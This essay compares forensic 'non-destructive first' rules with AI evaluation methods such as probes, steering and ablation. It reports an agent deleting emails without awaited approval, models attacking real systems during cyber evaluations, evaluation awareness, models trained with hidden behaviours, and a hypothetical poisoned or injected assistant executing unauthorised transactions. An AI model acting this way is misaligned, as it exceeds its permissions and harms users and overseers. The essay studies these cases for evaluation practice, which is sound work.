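# Should AI evaluations run non-destructive tests before destructive ones?

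## What is the forensic rule, and what would it mean for an AI system?

Forensic examiners work on objects that other people may need to examine later, such as a burnt appliance, a fibre or a sample of debris. Many of their tests change the object, and some use it up, so examiners first run the tests that leave it unchanged. People who evaluate AI systems also have both kinds of test. They can ask a system questions and study its answers, or they can remove or alter parts of the underlying model and see how this affects the output. Whether they should follow the forensic order, and whether doing so would preserve anything, depends on features of AI systems that physical evidence doesn't share.

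Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe an invented incident that illustrates the choice. A regulated financial advisory firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), a store of documents to search, a history of its dealings with customers, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the store, an instruction hidden in some input, a model update, or a weakness in the checks on the transaction tool. The firm, the model's supplier, and an outside regulator all investigate.

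Now suppose two of them disagree. The regulator's team wants to question the assistant by sending it client enquiries like the ones that went wrong, varying the details, and asking it to explain its recommendations. The supplier's engineers want to ablate the model, which means removing a component or a direction inside it to see whether the steering stops. The regulator fears that the engineers will hand back a different system from the one that misled the clients. The engineers can reply that they will work on a copy, and that a few hundred test conversations will change the live assistant, with its growing customer history, more than their experiments will.

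### The rule

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has a written rule for disputes of this kind over physical evidence. Its *Standard Practice for Examining and Preparing Items* (E860-22, 2022) covers items or systems that may have been involved in a specific incident and that are, or may reasonably become, the subject of litigation. It applies when an examination is necessary and likely to change the evidence.

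ASTM defines destructive testing as any testing, disassembly or other action likely to alter an item's "original, as-found nature, state, or condition" in a way that would "preclude or adversely affect additional examination and testing". ASTM's *Standard Practice for Examining And Preparing Items* (2007) uses the same wording, and the first version of the standard dates from 1982.

Under this definition, an action is destructive only if it is likely to alter the item and the alteration would make later examination impossible or worse. A scratch on the underside of a casing, where nobody will ever need to look, meets only the first condition. Taking a machine apart can meet both even if every piece survives, because the next examiner can no longer see how the pieces were arranged. Whether an action is destructive depends on what the next examiner can still do, and has little to do with how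 violent the action was or whether the examiner opened the item.

ASTM accepts that some characteristics of an item can be found only by destructive testing. Its rule is that practitioners run non-destructive tests first, then keep destructive tests to a minimum and document them thoroughly. Before any test, the practitioner records the item's as-found condition in words, photographs or another suitable form, and keeps a chain-of-custody record of where the item has been and who has held it. If comparable items, called exemplars, can be tested instead of the real one, the practitioner uses those. For example, an engineer who wants to know when a plastic housing melts can melt another housing of the same make. Whenever feasible, the practitioner also leaves enough of a substance intact for somebody else to test later.

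When a test is likely to preclude further examination, the ASTM procedure has the practitioner notify the client or the current owner of the evidence. The practitioner then recommends that the client notify the other known interested parties and let them take part, or at least witness and record the test. The procedure does not tell the practitioner to contact those parties directly. A practitioner who has compelling reasons to proceed without notice writes them down and keeps the document. These steps cover fewer tests than the standard's definition of destructive testing does. A test that only makes later examination worse would count as destructive but would not require notice under the procedure, although an earlier passage of the standard is worded more broadly.

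Practitioners may also depart from the whole procedure. According to ASTM, deviations are "not necessarily wrong or inferior", but practitioners should justify and document them. The rule is therefore a strong default, and an examiner who has a good reason may reverse the order.

ASTM did not write this standard with AI in mind. An appendix points to more specific standards for DNA, fibres, glass, fire debris and other materials, and its digital entries cover image processing, facial images and magnetic card readers. The subcommittee has had a more extensive rewrite on its agenda since January 2024 (ASTM, *Revision of E860-22 Standard Practice for Examining and Preparing Items*, 2024). Most AI evaluations also take place with no incident or lawsuit in view. Applying the rule to AI therefore means arguing by analogy, starting from the rule's purpose.

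### What the order protects

An examiner who runs a non-destructive test first can usually still run a destructive one afterwards, but the reverse order may leave nothing to test. A chemist who has dissolved the only sample, for example, cannot go back and photograph it. An examiner who does not yet know which test will matter therefore has good reason to start with the non-destructive ones, even if nobody else will ever see the item.

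The order also protects other people. ASTM uses the legal term spoliation for the loss, destruction or material alteration of evidence by someone responsible for preserving it. It says spoliation may occur when a change significantly impairs the opportunity of other interested parties "to obtain the same evidentiary value" as an earlier investigator did. An American Bar Association article describes one case, *Robertet Flavors v. Tri-Form Construction*, in which the owner of a building with leaking windows sued the construction manager and the subcontractor who had installed them. During the suit, the owner carried out destructive tests and replaced the whole window system without telling the other parties, who could then no longer inspect the disputed work. The New Jersey Supreme Court nonetheless held that dismissing the owner's claim would be too harsh a penalty.

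The same conduct usually serves both of these purposes, but it can serve one and fail the other, which happens easily with AI. In the incident that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe, the supplier saves and cryptographically signs the model's weights, and the firm freezes its document store and exports its records. The regulator can keep only transcripts and the version names that others report to it, and later learns that the supplier has already updated the model. The supplier still has the original, so it is not permanently lost, but the regulator has lost its chance to examine it and cannot verify that the model now answering its questions is the one that misled the clients.

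### The parts of a deployed system

What an examiner of the financial assistant would have to preserve depends on how the assistant works. The assistant is built around a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values training sets. When a request arrives, software turns the text into numbers and passes them through the model layer by layer. The intermediate results are called activations. The model produces its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece joins the input for the next. The context window is the text the model can process at once: the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has fetched.

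The clients dealt with more than the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat information about the deployment configuration (the system prompt, the permissions and tools, and the software that builds prompts and manages the interaction) separately from access to the model. They point out that the surrounding software can affect performance significantly while the model stays the same. A deployed system is a model in use together with its prompts, memory, document store, tools, filters and serving software. Its state is everything in it that affects the next output, including the weights and whatever it has stored from earlier use.

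These parts last for very different lengths of time. The table follows Dehghantanha and Homayoun's ranking, from the shortest-lived to the most stable, but leaves out a few layers.

| Part | What it holds | What happens to it in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Intermediate results for the current request | New computation overwrites them within or between requests |
| Context window | The full text given to the model for one request | It usually vanishes with the request unless the operator logs it |
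| Logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | They grow, if the operator has switched logging on |
| Document store | The material that the system searches | It changes as people add, remove or re-index documents |
| Persistent memory | Notes and records kept from earlier sessions | The system adds to it as it works |
| Weights | The trained parameters | They stay as they are until the supplier replaces or retrains the model |

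People who assume that asking a question is harmless tend to have the bottom row in mind. Running a model on a question doesn't change its weights. If the system also starts afresh with each conversation, it begins each one with the same weights, the same system prompt and an otherwise empty context, which the software discards at the end. An evaluator could hold a hundred such conversations and leave the next evaluator with the same system, apart from longer logs and any update the supplier makes in the meantime.

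Many assistants no longer work that way. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send emails, run commands and control a web browser. They installed it on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action, and compared successive images to find which files each action had changed. OpenClaw keeps its memory largely in plain text files. One of them, MEMORY.md, goes into the system prompt. OpenClaw also keeps daily notes, and its standing instructions are to read the two most recent at the start of a session. Something a user asks it to remember on Monday can therefore affect its answers on Tuesday, and Gruber and Hilgert warn that the same request can produce different outcomes at different times.

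The study also found that OpenClaw saves transcripts of its conversations but not the full context that the model received at each step. When the program starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. An examiner who restarts a stopped assistant to question it could therefore erase some of its logs before asking anything.

OpenClaw was also involved in a real incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told the agent to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. Instead, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, and she stopped it only by running to her computer and killing its processes. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue explained that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces older parts of a long conversation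 with a summary, and that the summary had left out her instruction.

Yue then questioned the agent. Its reply, as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent said it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. The file was MEMORY.md, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, and its contents survive compaction. The published accounts don't make clear whether the agent edited the file before Yue's question or in response to it. Anyone who examined the agent the next day would have found a new standing rule about getting approval, though nobody had inspected the model's internals or changed its weights. The agent's reply was also poor evidence about the cause because, by Yue's account,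 the instruction had already dropped out of its context and her question had just restated it.

### Kinds of access and kinds of test

A black-box test uses only the system's inputs and outputs. White-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activations, allows both passive reading and intervention. Passive reading means recording or decoding activations without changing the computation. It also includes reading logs or stored memory, which doesn't require access to the weights. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights to see how the output changes. Ablation is an intervention that removes something, and steering is one that adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations while the model runs.

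Researchers tend to sort tests by the access they require, which is a poor guide to whether a test is destructive. In the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, white-box access covers both viewing a model's internal states, which is non-destructive, and changing them. Grey-box access, their intermediate level, covers both reading output probabilities, which changes nothing, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which produces different weights. Even black-box access includes permission to switch off the safety filters that screen inputs and outputs, so an evaluator can alter the deployed system without seeing inside the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and document store but none of the model's internals.

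Real investigations mix these methods. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's researchers cut a saved transcript at a point of interest, inserted a question, and sampled the model's answer. They decoded activations, which is passive reading. They also edited the evidence in the transcripts and re-ran the model from there to see whether it would still take the harmful action. This last method is an experiment, but it counts as a black-box test here because it changes only the input.

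The researchers could not use up the evidence in this work, because they had the transcripts and could sample from them repeatedly. But what they looked at first still mattered. In July, Anthropic had reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this interpretation on the models' own written reasoning. After further tests, Anthropic withdrew the interpretation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's statements alone. For one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, making it clearer that the environment was real, short of saying so outright, had not meaningfully changed what the model did.

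*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers rebuilt the original evaluation in simulation, watched what the model did, and asked it questions. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Observation and questioning are both black-box methods, but here they gave conflicting evidence.

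The regulator and the engineers are therefore arguing about two questions. The first is factual: which tests change the assistant's state in a way that would hamper the next examiner? Comparing the state before and after a test would largely answer it, and the answer may differ between two assistants built on the same model. The second is about inference: in which order do the tests teach evaluators the most? This question would remain even if every test ran on a fresh copy of the assistant, because evaluators choose and interpret each test in light of the previous one. The two questions may call for different orders. An early look at the activations might change nothing in the assistant and still show the regulator's team what to ask.

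## How well does the rule work in forensic practice?

The regulator and the supplier's engineers want to run different tests on one assistant. Forensic laboratories have the same problem when a fingerprint examiner, a DNA analyst and a handwriting expert all need the same sheet of paper. Under ASTM's rule, they start with the tests that leave the paper unchanged. The rule doesn't specify which tests those are, and experiments have shown that whether a test counts as leaving the paper unchanged depends on what the next examiner hopes to find.

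### Fingermarks on paper

A finger that touches paper leaves a little sweat and oil, usually too faint to see. The amino acids in the sweat soak into the paper and stay where they are, so a chemical that reacts with them can reveal the ridge pattern. Other chemicals react with the oils. *Latent Print Development*, a chapter by Yamashita, French and colleagues in a US National Institute of Justice handbook, describes how examiners combine these methods. They first inspect the item under a bright light, a forensic light source or a laser. They then apply the treatments in a recommended sequence and document the prints that appear at each step. According to the chapter, a different order could make later treatments ineffective.

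Examiners use light first because it adds nothing to the paper and washes nothing away. Many surfaces fluoresce under ultraviolet or violet light, and blood shows up dark against the glow. According to the UK Home Office's *Fingerprint Source Book*, examiners can look for bloody marks this way before trying any other technique, and long-wave ultraviolet, violet or blue light doesn't affect DNA typing.

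Light also finds marks that the later treatments miss. Bécue (2026), in *Interpol review of fingermark composition and visualization 2022-2025*, describes an analysis of casework on 11 vehicles and 15 scenes. Examiners found 655 marks, 364 with light and 291 with powders and chemicals, and only 4% were found by both approaches. These figures suggest that skipping the light examination would have lost many marks, but they can't show how many of the 364 the chemicals would have ruined, because the examiners used light first.

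The order of the chemicals follows from how they work. In one common sequence for paper, the examiner briefly soaks the sheet in indanedione-zinc, which reacts with amino acids, warms it, and looks for glowing ridges under a laser. Ninhydrin, which also reacts with amino acids, can then bring out more detail. Physical developer, a silver solution that detects oils, comes last because it requires a series of baths, and the amino-acid reagents tend to fail on marks that have been under water. An examiner who began with physical developer would probably lose most of what the other two could have shown.

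Even a successful result may not last. Daylight weakens the glow of indanedione-zinc, and one group in Bécue's review advises examiners to keep the paper in the dark and photograph the marks within two days.

### What the fingerprint sequence does to DNA

This sequence suits the fingerprint examiner, but a DNA analyst may want the skin cells in the same mark. Bathrick, Norsworthy and colleagues (2021), in *DNA recovery after sequential processing of latent fingerprints on copy paper*, measured how each step affects the amount of DNA an analyst can recover. One donor made 144 prints over nine days, pressing each finger onto the paper until a scale read 2 kg. The researchers left 12 prints untreated and divided the rest into groups of eight or ten. They treated some groups with a single reagent and others with part or all of one of three sequences.

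The researchers then swabbed every print and tried to build a DNA profile, which lists the variants, or alleles, that a person carries at certain sites in the genome. A full profile in this study had 46 alleles. The researchers also counted the profiles good enough for CODIS, the US DNA database system. To qualify, a profile needed alleles from at least eight sites, in a combination that no more than about one person in ten million would match.

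Of the untreated prints, 42% qualified, compared with 13% of all prints treated with only one reagent. The harm varied widely by reagent. Untreated prints yielded about 19 alleles on average, while prints treated with DFO, an older amino-acid reagent, and viewed under a laser yielded about one. Indanedione-zinc did far less harm, as the table shows.

| Treatment before swabbing | Prints | Share fit for CODIS |
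|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 42% |
| Indanedione-zinc | 10 | 40% |
| Indanedione-zinc, ninhydrin | 10 | 40% |
| Indanedione-zinc, ninhydrin, Oil Red O (a dye for oils) | 10 | 10% |
| Indanedione-zinc, ninhydrin, Oil Red O, physical developer | 10 | 0% |
| Indanedione-zinc with laser | 10 | 20% |
| Indanedione-zinc with laser, ninhydrin | 10 | 10% |
| Indanedione-zinc with laser, ninhydrin, physical developer | 10 | 0% |
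| DFO with laser, alone or with further treatments | 30 | 0% |

The groups were small, so some of these steps represent one or two prints. The laser's effect is the hardest to judge. Ten seconds of exposure made no statistically significant difference to the amount of DNA, the number of alleles or the signal strength. But the share of usable profiles after indanedione-zinc fell from four in ten to two in ten, so Bathrick and colleagues advise some caution, though chance could easily explain a difference of two prints. Bécue summarises a later experiment on plastic bags in which a sequence that began with a laser of the same wavelength and power led to more alleles, for reasons still unknown.

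The losses from DFO and physical developer are much more convincing, because they were large and appeared on several measures. Bathrick and colleagues suggest several causes but did not isolate the effect of each. Each soaking can wash cells away. DFO requires 20 minutes in an oven at 100°C, and physical developer exposes the DNA to strong acid and metal ions. The study's main weakness is its single donor, whose untreated prints still varied from 5 to 34 alleles. The researchers also collected the DNA only with cotton swabs, which can retain up to half of what they pick up.

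They advise fingerprint examiners and DNA analysts to decide together, before anyone starts, which analyses to carry out, and to leave out DFO and physical developer if they want DNA. A DNA analyst who joins the case after the fingerprint work may find no DNA left, even if the fingerprint examiner followed the recommended order exactly.

### Destructive for which examination?

Later experiments gave mixed results. In one that Bécue reports, researchers put saliva on several materials and then ran the fingerprint treatments. The sequence did not harm the DNA on plastic, metal, tape or rubber, but ninhydrin significantly hampered DNA recovery from paper and wood, and the researchers recommend avoiding it when DNA matters. Bathrick and colleagues had seen little or no further loss when they added ninhydrin after indanedione-zinc. The two experiments may disagree because they used different samples.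 According to *Effects of solvent-based adhesive removal on the subsequent dual analysis*, DNA loss depends on the type of sample, the surface and the details of processing.

Taking the DNA first doesn't remove the conflict. In another experiment in Bécue's review, researchers compared both orders on plastic. Sampling for DNA first substantially damaged the fingermarks, and swabs did more harm than tape. Dusting with powder first reduced the DNA. In either order, enough material usually survived for the second examination. However, the marks came from one donor and were rich in skin oil, and the oil made them easier to detect than most marks in real cases.

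The most awkward results for the rule concern evidence other than DNA. One team soaked paper in cocaine, treated it with fingerprint reagents, and measured how much of the drug remained. They could recover none after using ninhydrin. They recommended DFO or plain indanedione, each of which reduced the recoverable cocaine by between a fifth and a third. But DFO ruined nearly all the DNA in Bathrick and colleagues' experiment, so an examiner who chose it to protect the drug evidence might well lose the DNA.

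A single treatment can be destructive for one measurement of an object and harmless for another. Researchers treated plastic bags with superglue fumes, a standard way to develop fingermarks on plastic, and the fumes added peaks to the bags' infrared spectrum. They caused no detectable change in the bags' carbon and hydrogen isotope ratios, which can help trace where plastic came from.

These results mean that an examiner has to specify a later examination before applying ASTM's definition of a destructive test. For example, an examiner can call superglue fuming non-destructive only after deciding that no one will need the infrared spectrum.

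Sometimes a gentler method eases the conflict. Morgan and Prinz (2023), in *Development of Improved DNA Collection and Extraction Methods for Handled Documents*, point out that cutting or wet-swabbing a document prevents further analyses of the paper. They instead tried vacuuming the sheet gently, catching the cells on a swab inside a pipette. They recovered some DNA, but yields were low with every method they tried, and each comparison used only three volunteers.

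### A scan that seems to change nothing

Fingerprint reagents wet and stain the paper, so people expect them to do some damage. X-ray imaging is considered less harmful. Researchers who study ancient bones often make a detailed three-dimensional scan before they drill for DNA, because drilling destroys structures that other specialists want to measure. The scan passes X-rays through the bone from many angles, and the bone usually looks the same afterwards.

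Doubts arose when very detailed scans at synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, darkened the enamel of some teeth. Ultraviolet light could reverse the darkening, but the darkening showed that the X-rays were affecting the material. Immel, Le Cabec and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of X-ray irradiation on ancient DNA in sub-fossil bones*, therefore exposed crushed bones and teeth from 38 Ice Age animals to measured doses and compared them with unexposed portions of the same specimens.

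Immel and colleagues measured the dose in grays, a unit of absorbed radiation. They saw no effect on the DNA below 200 gray, a negligible or undetectable effect between 200 and 2,000 gray, and a clear decline above 2,000 gray. At 170,000 gray, almost no DNA remained that they could copy for analysis. The often-quoted threshold of 200 gray is therefore a cautious detection limit, which they chose partly because they had few samples just above it.

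The damage could also mislead an examiner who made only one kind of measurement. In a realistic synchrotron scan that delivered 720 gray, the number of DNA molecules appeared to rise in two of the three samples, probably because the radiation had broken long molecules into pieces that the counting method registered separately. Breaks can also weaken the evidence that the DNA is old. Geneticists tell ancient DNA from modern contamination by the characteristic chemical damage at the ends of its fragments, and each new break creates ends that mostly lack this damage.

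Ordinary laboratory scanners usually deliver far less than 200 gray. In *Advancing responsible genomic analyses of ancient mollusc shells*, Martin-Roy, Thyrring and colleagues (2024) divided powder from each of five shells into four portions. One portion received no radiation, and the others received one, ten or a hundred times the dose of a routine scan. They found no significant effect on the DNA, even at the highest dose of about 60 gray. The design is strong because it compares portions of the same shell, but five shells are too few to rule out a small effect.

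In *µCT scanning effects on aDNA and a multi-step workflow*, Menéndez, Luisi and colleagues (2026) compared 50 scanned petrous bones from Argentina with 43 unscanned ones from the same archaeological sites. The petrous bone, the dense part of the skull around the inner ear, is now the preferred source of ancient human DNA. None of six measures of DNA quality and contamination differed significantly between the two groups, although one measure of contamination came close.

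This is reassuring about large effects but can't exclude small ones. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and they had chosen unusually complete bones for scanning. If those bones also started with better DNA, that could have masked some harm from the scan. Menéndez and colleagues make the same point and don't claim to have proved scanning harmless. They also cite evidence that scanning may reduce the collagen laboratories can extract from bone, which could affect radiocarbon dating. They still recommend scanning before sampling, since drilling certainly destroys the inner ear.

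### Keeping a running total

Radiation doses add up in a dead bone because it has no living cells to repair its DNA. A curator who approves each scan because it seems harmless on its own could eventually approve too many. Immel and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record the settings and geometry of every scan and give that record to the curator. Before anyone scans the specimen again, the curator can estimate the total dose so far and check whether an existing scan would do.

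A simple count of scans wouldn't be enough, because the dose varies widely between scans. If a hundred routine doses came to about 60 gray in the shell experiment, one routine scan delivers roughly 0.6 gray, and it would take more than 300 scans to reach 200 gray. The single synchrotron scan in Immel and colleagues' study delivered 720 gray.

A cumulative record shows all the tests done on an item, whoever did them, while a chain-of-custody record only tracks who held it. The cumulative record matters most when each test is too mild to leave a visible mark. It also helps a later examiner interpret a poor result, because a heavily scanned bone with little DNA may have had plenty when it was excavated.

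### Copying a disk, capturing memory

Digital evidence seems to avoid these problems, since an examiner can copy it. Switching on a suspect's computer would alter it, because the operating system writes logs, updates file timestamps, and may overwrite deleted material. Examiners therefore usually connect the disk to their own equipment through a write blocker, a device that lets them read the disk but stops commands that would change it. They copy every bit, including the space where deleted files may survive. Then they compute a hash of both the original and the copy, which is a short value based on the entire contents. If the hashes match, the examiner can treat the contents as identical.

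Examiners store the original and analyze a copy. If they damage the copy, they can make another, so the order of the analyses hardly matters to anyone who examines the evidence later. The method has limits even for disks, because a solid-state drive can erase deleted data on its own whenever it has power, and a write blocker doesn't prevent this.

Live memory is much harder to preserve. A running computer's memory holds its active programs, its network connections and often the keys to its encrypted files, and nearly all of this disappears soon after the power goes off. To capture it, an examiner usually has to run a program on the machine, which takes up memory and may overwrite the data the examiner wanted. The computer also keeps working during the capture, so the beginning of the copy may be older than the end, and the copy may combine contents that were never in memory at the same time.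 A second examiner can't repeat the capture to check it, because the memory has changed since.

The best-known guidance on this problem is RFC 3227, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, which Dominique Brezinski and Tom Killalea wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2002. They advise collecting evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. For a typical computer, they start with the processor's registers and cache, then move to the network tables, the list of running processes and the main memory. They then collect temporary files, followed by the disk, and leave logs held on other machines, the physical set-up and archived backups until last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's ranking for AI systems applies the same idea.

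Suppose the police find a laptop running, with its encrypted disk unlocked. An examiner who cares only about leaving the disk unchanged might cut the power and make an exact copy, but the copy may be unreadable. An examiner who follows the order of volatility captures the memory first. This alters part of the memory and may leave traces on the disk, but it may save the key needed to decrypt the disk.

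Brezinski and Killalea tell examiners to be careful even when they need to work fast. Examiners should change as little as possible, run their tools from protected media instead of trusting the programs on the machine, and write down what they did and when. Brezinski and Killalea also advise collecting first and analysing later. An examiner who stops to study one process may lose the rest of the memory.

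### When examiners change the order

ASTM's order is meant to limit the harm examiners do, and the order of volatility is meant to limit what is lost by waiting. The two conflict when examiners can collect the most fragile evidence only by disturbing something else. They then have to compare the harm from disturbing it with the harm from waiting.

They may also reverse the usual order because one question matters more than another. Short-wave ultraviolet light can reveal fingermarks without chemicals, so it would seem to belong near the start of the sequence, but it also damages DNA. Bathrick and colleagues used it to decontaminate their test paper before the donor touched it. One team that tested this kind of imaging dismissed the risk to DNA because, as Bécue quotes them, a number of working laboratories already swab for DNA before they look for fingermarks, which puts physical sampling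 ahead of a light-based method.

Examiners can sometimes avoid the choice by using a part of the evidence that nobody else needs. Some chemical tests that identify blood require the examiner to remove a sample, which destroys any ridges there. The *Fingerprint Source Book* suggests taking the sample from a smear beside the fingermark.

Laboratories may also leave a gentler method until later because it is slow and expensive. In *Expanding the Efficacy of Fingermark Enhancement Using ToF-SIMS*, Charlton, Costa and colleagues (2023) used an instrument that maps the chemicals on a surface and can recover ridge detail that standard treatments have missed. Each image took almost 37 minutes, and few police laboratories own the equipment. The team expects laboratories to use it only after quicker and cheaper treatments have failed, even if those treatments have altered the mark.

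The setting can rule out less destructive methods. Luminol, a spray that makes traces of blood glow, easily damages the fine detail of a fingermark. The *Fingerprint Source Book* reserves it for cases where examiners don't need that detail and other methods would work poorly, such as searching a dark or patterned carpet.

Much of this still depends on judgement. Yamashita and colleagues write that several factors may influence an examiner's choice, including the seriousness of the crime, the consequences of destructive processing and the examinations still to come. Competent laboratories can therefore disagree. In a British exercise in 2022 and 2023, the organisers sent laboratories a piece of brown paper with overlapping fingermarks, one of them bloody. After the amino-acid reagents, 58% of the laboratories used at least one dye for blood, and 42% ruled such dyes out. Several participants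 had also labelled marks by writing on the items in pen, and later treatments sometimes revealed ridges under the ink.

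## Which tests of an AI system are destructive?

To apply ASTM's definition of a destructive test to an AI system, an evaluator has to determine what each method changes, how long the change lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. As with the fingerprint reagents, whether a method is destructive also depends on what later examiners will need.

How much access an evaluator has is separate from whether a test alters the system. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can let outsiders use some white-box tools through an interface without handing over the weights. An evaluator might steer a model without holding a copy of it, or hold a complete copy and only record its activations. The table therefore sorts the methods by both access and alteration.

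| What the test alters | Tests that use only inputs and outputs | Tests that use activations or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects later outputs | Questioning a system that keeps nothing between conversations | Passive reading with a linear probe, logit lens, sparse autoencoder or activation oracle |
| Something temporary | Changing the instructions within one conversation | Steering; ablation while the model runs |
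| Something lasting | Questioning a system that writes to memory | Ablation written into the weights; fine-tuning |

Some lasting changes aren't destructive. For example, if an assistant saves a note that somebody asked about the weather, the note may never matter to anyone.

### Asking questions

Even when a system starts afresh with each conversation, a question can leave traces on the operator's computers.

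A test question can leave a trace in the logs. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its model Claude Fable 5, so a record of the question could remain for a month after the conversation ended. The record doesn't affect the model's next answer unless somebody uses it, for example by training on it.

Another trace is the key-value cache. As a model processes a prompt, the software stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token of the answer. Many servers keep these results for a while and reuse them when another request begins with exactly the same text, which should make the next answer faster without changing it.

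Some assistants, such as OpenClaw, save notes for later sessions. An evaluator may be able to delete whatever a test added to memory, but must find it first, and deleting it won't correct a later summary that drew on it. The assistant may also use its tools in response to a test question, and restoring its memory won't recall an email it sent or reverse a transaction it made.

### Reading activations

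The simplest way to decode activations is a linear probe. Suppose the engineers want to measure how strongly the financial assistant's model represents a formal tone. They collect pairs of prompts that differ mainly in formality, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences within the pairs. This gives them a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. To score a new prompt, they multiply its activation by the direction, number by number, and add up the products.

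Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and an activation of (5, 5) scores 7. The engineers calculate the score on a copy of the activation, while the original continues through the model.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe in this way from only 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to tell ordinary user requests from benchmark questions in six models. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

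Other tools give the examiner more than a single score. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours. One was the logit lens. A language model's final matrix converts its last activations into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this matrix to activations from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would produce if the computation stopped there.

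Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break each activation down into a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. One might be active on formal prose and another on legal terms. This is passive reading as long as the results stay outside the model. Some researchers replace the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is an intervention because the reconstruction is never perfect.

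An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions in ordinary language about the first model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives the activations at reserved positions in its own prompt. Building one therefore involves training only the copy, while the model under study just supplies the activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained its oracles on about a million examples, which took 10 hours of time on a GPU (the kind of processor that most language models run on) for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours, on newer chips, for one with 70 billion.

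All these tools need activations, so someone has to run the model on some text. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 general-purpose prompts for several of their tools. If the engineers sent such prompts to the live financial assistant, it might store them like any other enquiry. The method would then have altered the deployed system, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged.

Replaying saved text avoids this. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues ran recorded transcripts through a model with frozen weights and collected its activations, even when a different model had produced the transcript. The engineers could do the same with the conversations in which the assistant misled its clients. They would run only the model, so the assistant's software could not write to memory or call a tool.

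### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h, giving h + αv. For example, with h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, the new activation is (3.8, 3.4). The later layers compute from the new values, so if v represents formality, the reply will probably be more formal.

Anyone who knows α and v can subtract αv to recover (2, 1). Engineers rarely need to, because they can stop adding the vector and the software will compute new activations for the next request from the same weights.

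The same direction can be used both to read a model's activations and to steer them. Heidari and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations, scaled to the typical size of an activation, at strengths between −1 and 1. When they steered four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, the models became more likely to say that somebody was testing them. The average rating for such statements rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. At some large strengths, one model returned empty responses, which the researchers left out of the averages. An evaluator can learn little about the feature from an empty response, because the intervention has broken the computation.

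An unsteered answer is useful for comparison. The steering tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' study returned both a normal and a steered reply from the model to every question.

Steering can have effects after the engineer stops adding the vector. The steered reply becomes part of the conversation, and an assistant with a memory may save some of it. The key-value cache may also hold results computed under steering.

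A cache experiment in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) suggests that this could matter. Li gave models a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is pending, and the order's current status. After the models processed the whole prompt, Li replaced the cached results for the status with those for a different status. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, their decisions still followed the old status almost entirely. When Li also recomputed the cache for all the text after the status, the decisions followed the new status.

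Li's explanation is that the model works out the decision while processing the prompt and stores it at later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. Li did not test steering, but if an engineer steers a model while it processes a prompt and stops steering before it answers, the cache could well carry the effect into the answer. On a server that reuses cached text, the effect could even reach the next conversation. Engineers can prevent this by clearing the cache after each test.

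### Ablation while the model runs

An engineer who ablates part of a model has to decide what to replace its output with. Suppose one component contributes 7 units of formality on the current prompt. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over many ordinary prompts, say 4. Resampling replaces it with the component's value on some other prompt, say 2.

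The choice affects what the engineer can conclude. Setting the component to zero may make the output collapse for reasons unrelated to formality, because the component may never be zero in normal use. The mean removes what was specific to this prompt and keeps the usual level, but the model may never produce that average either. A resampled value is one the model did produce, but the result depends on which other prompt the engineer picked.

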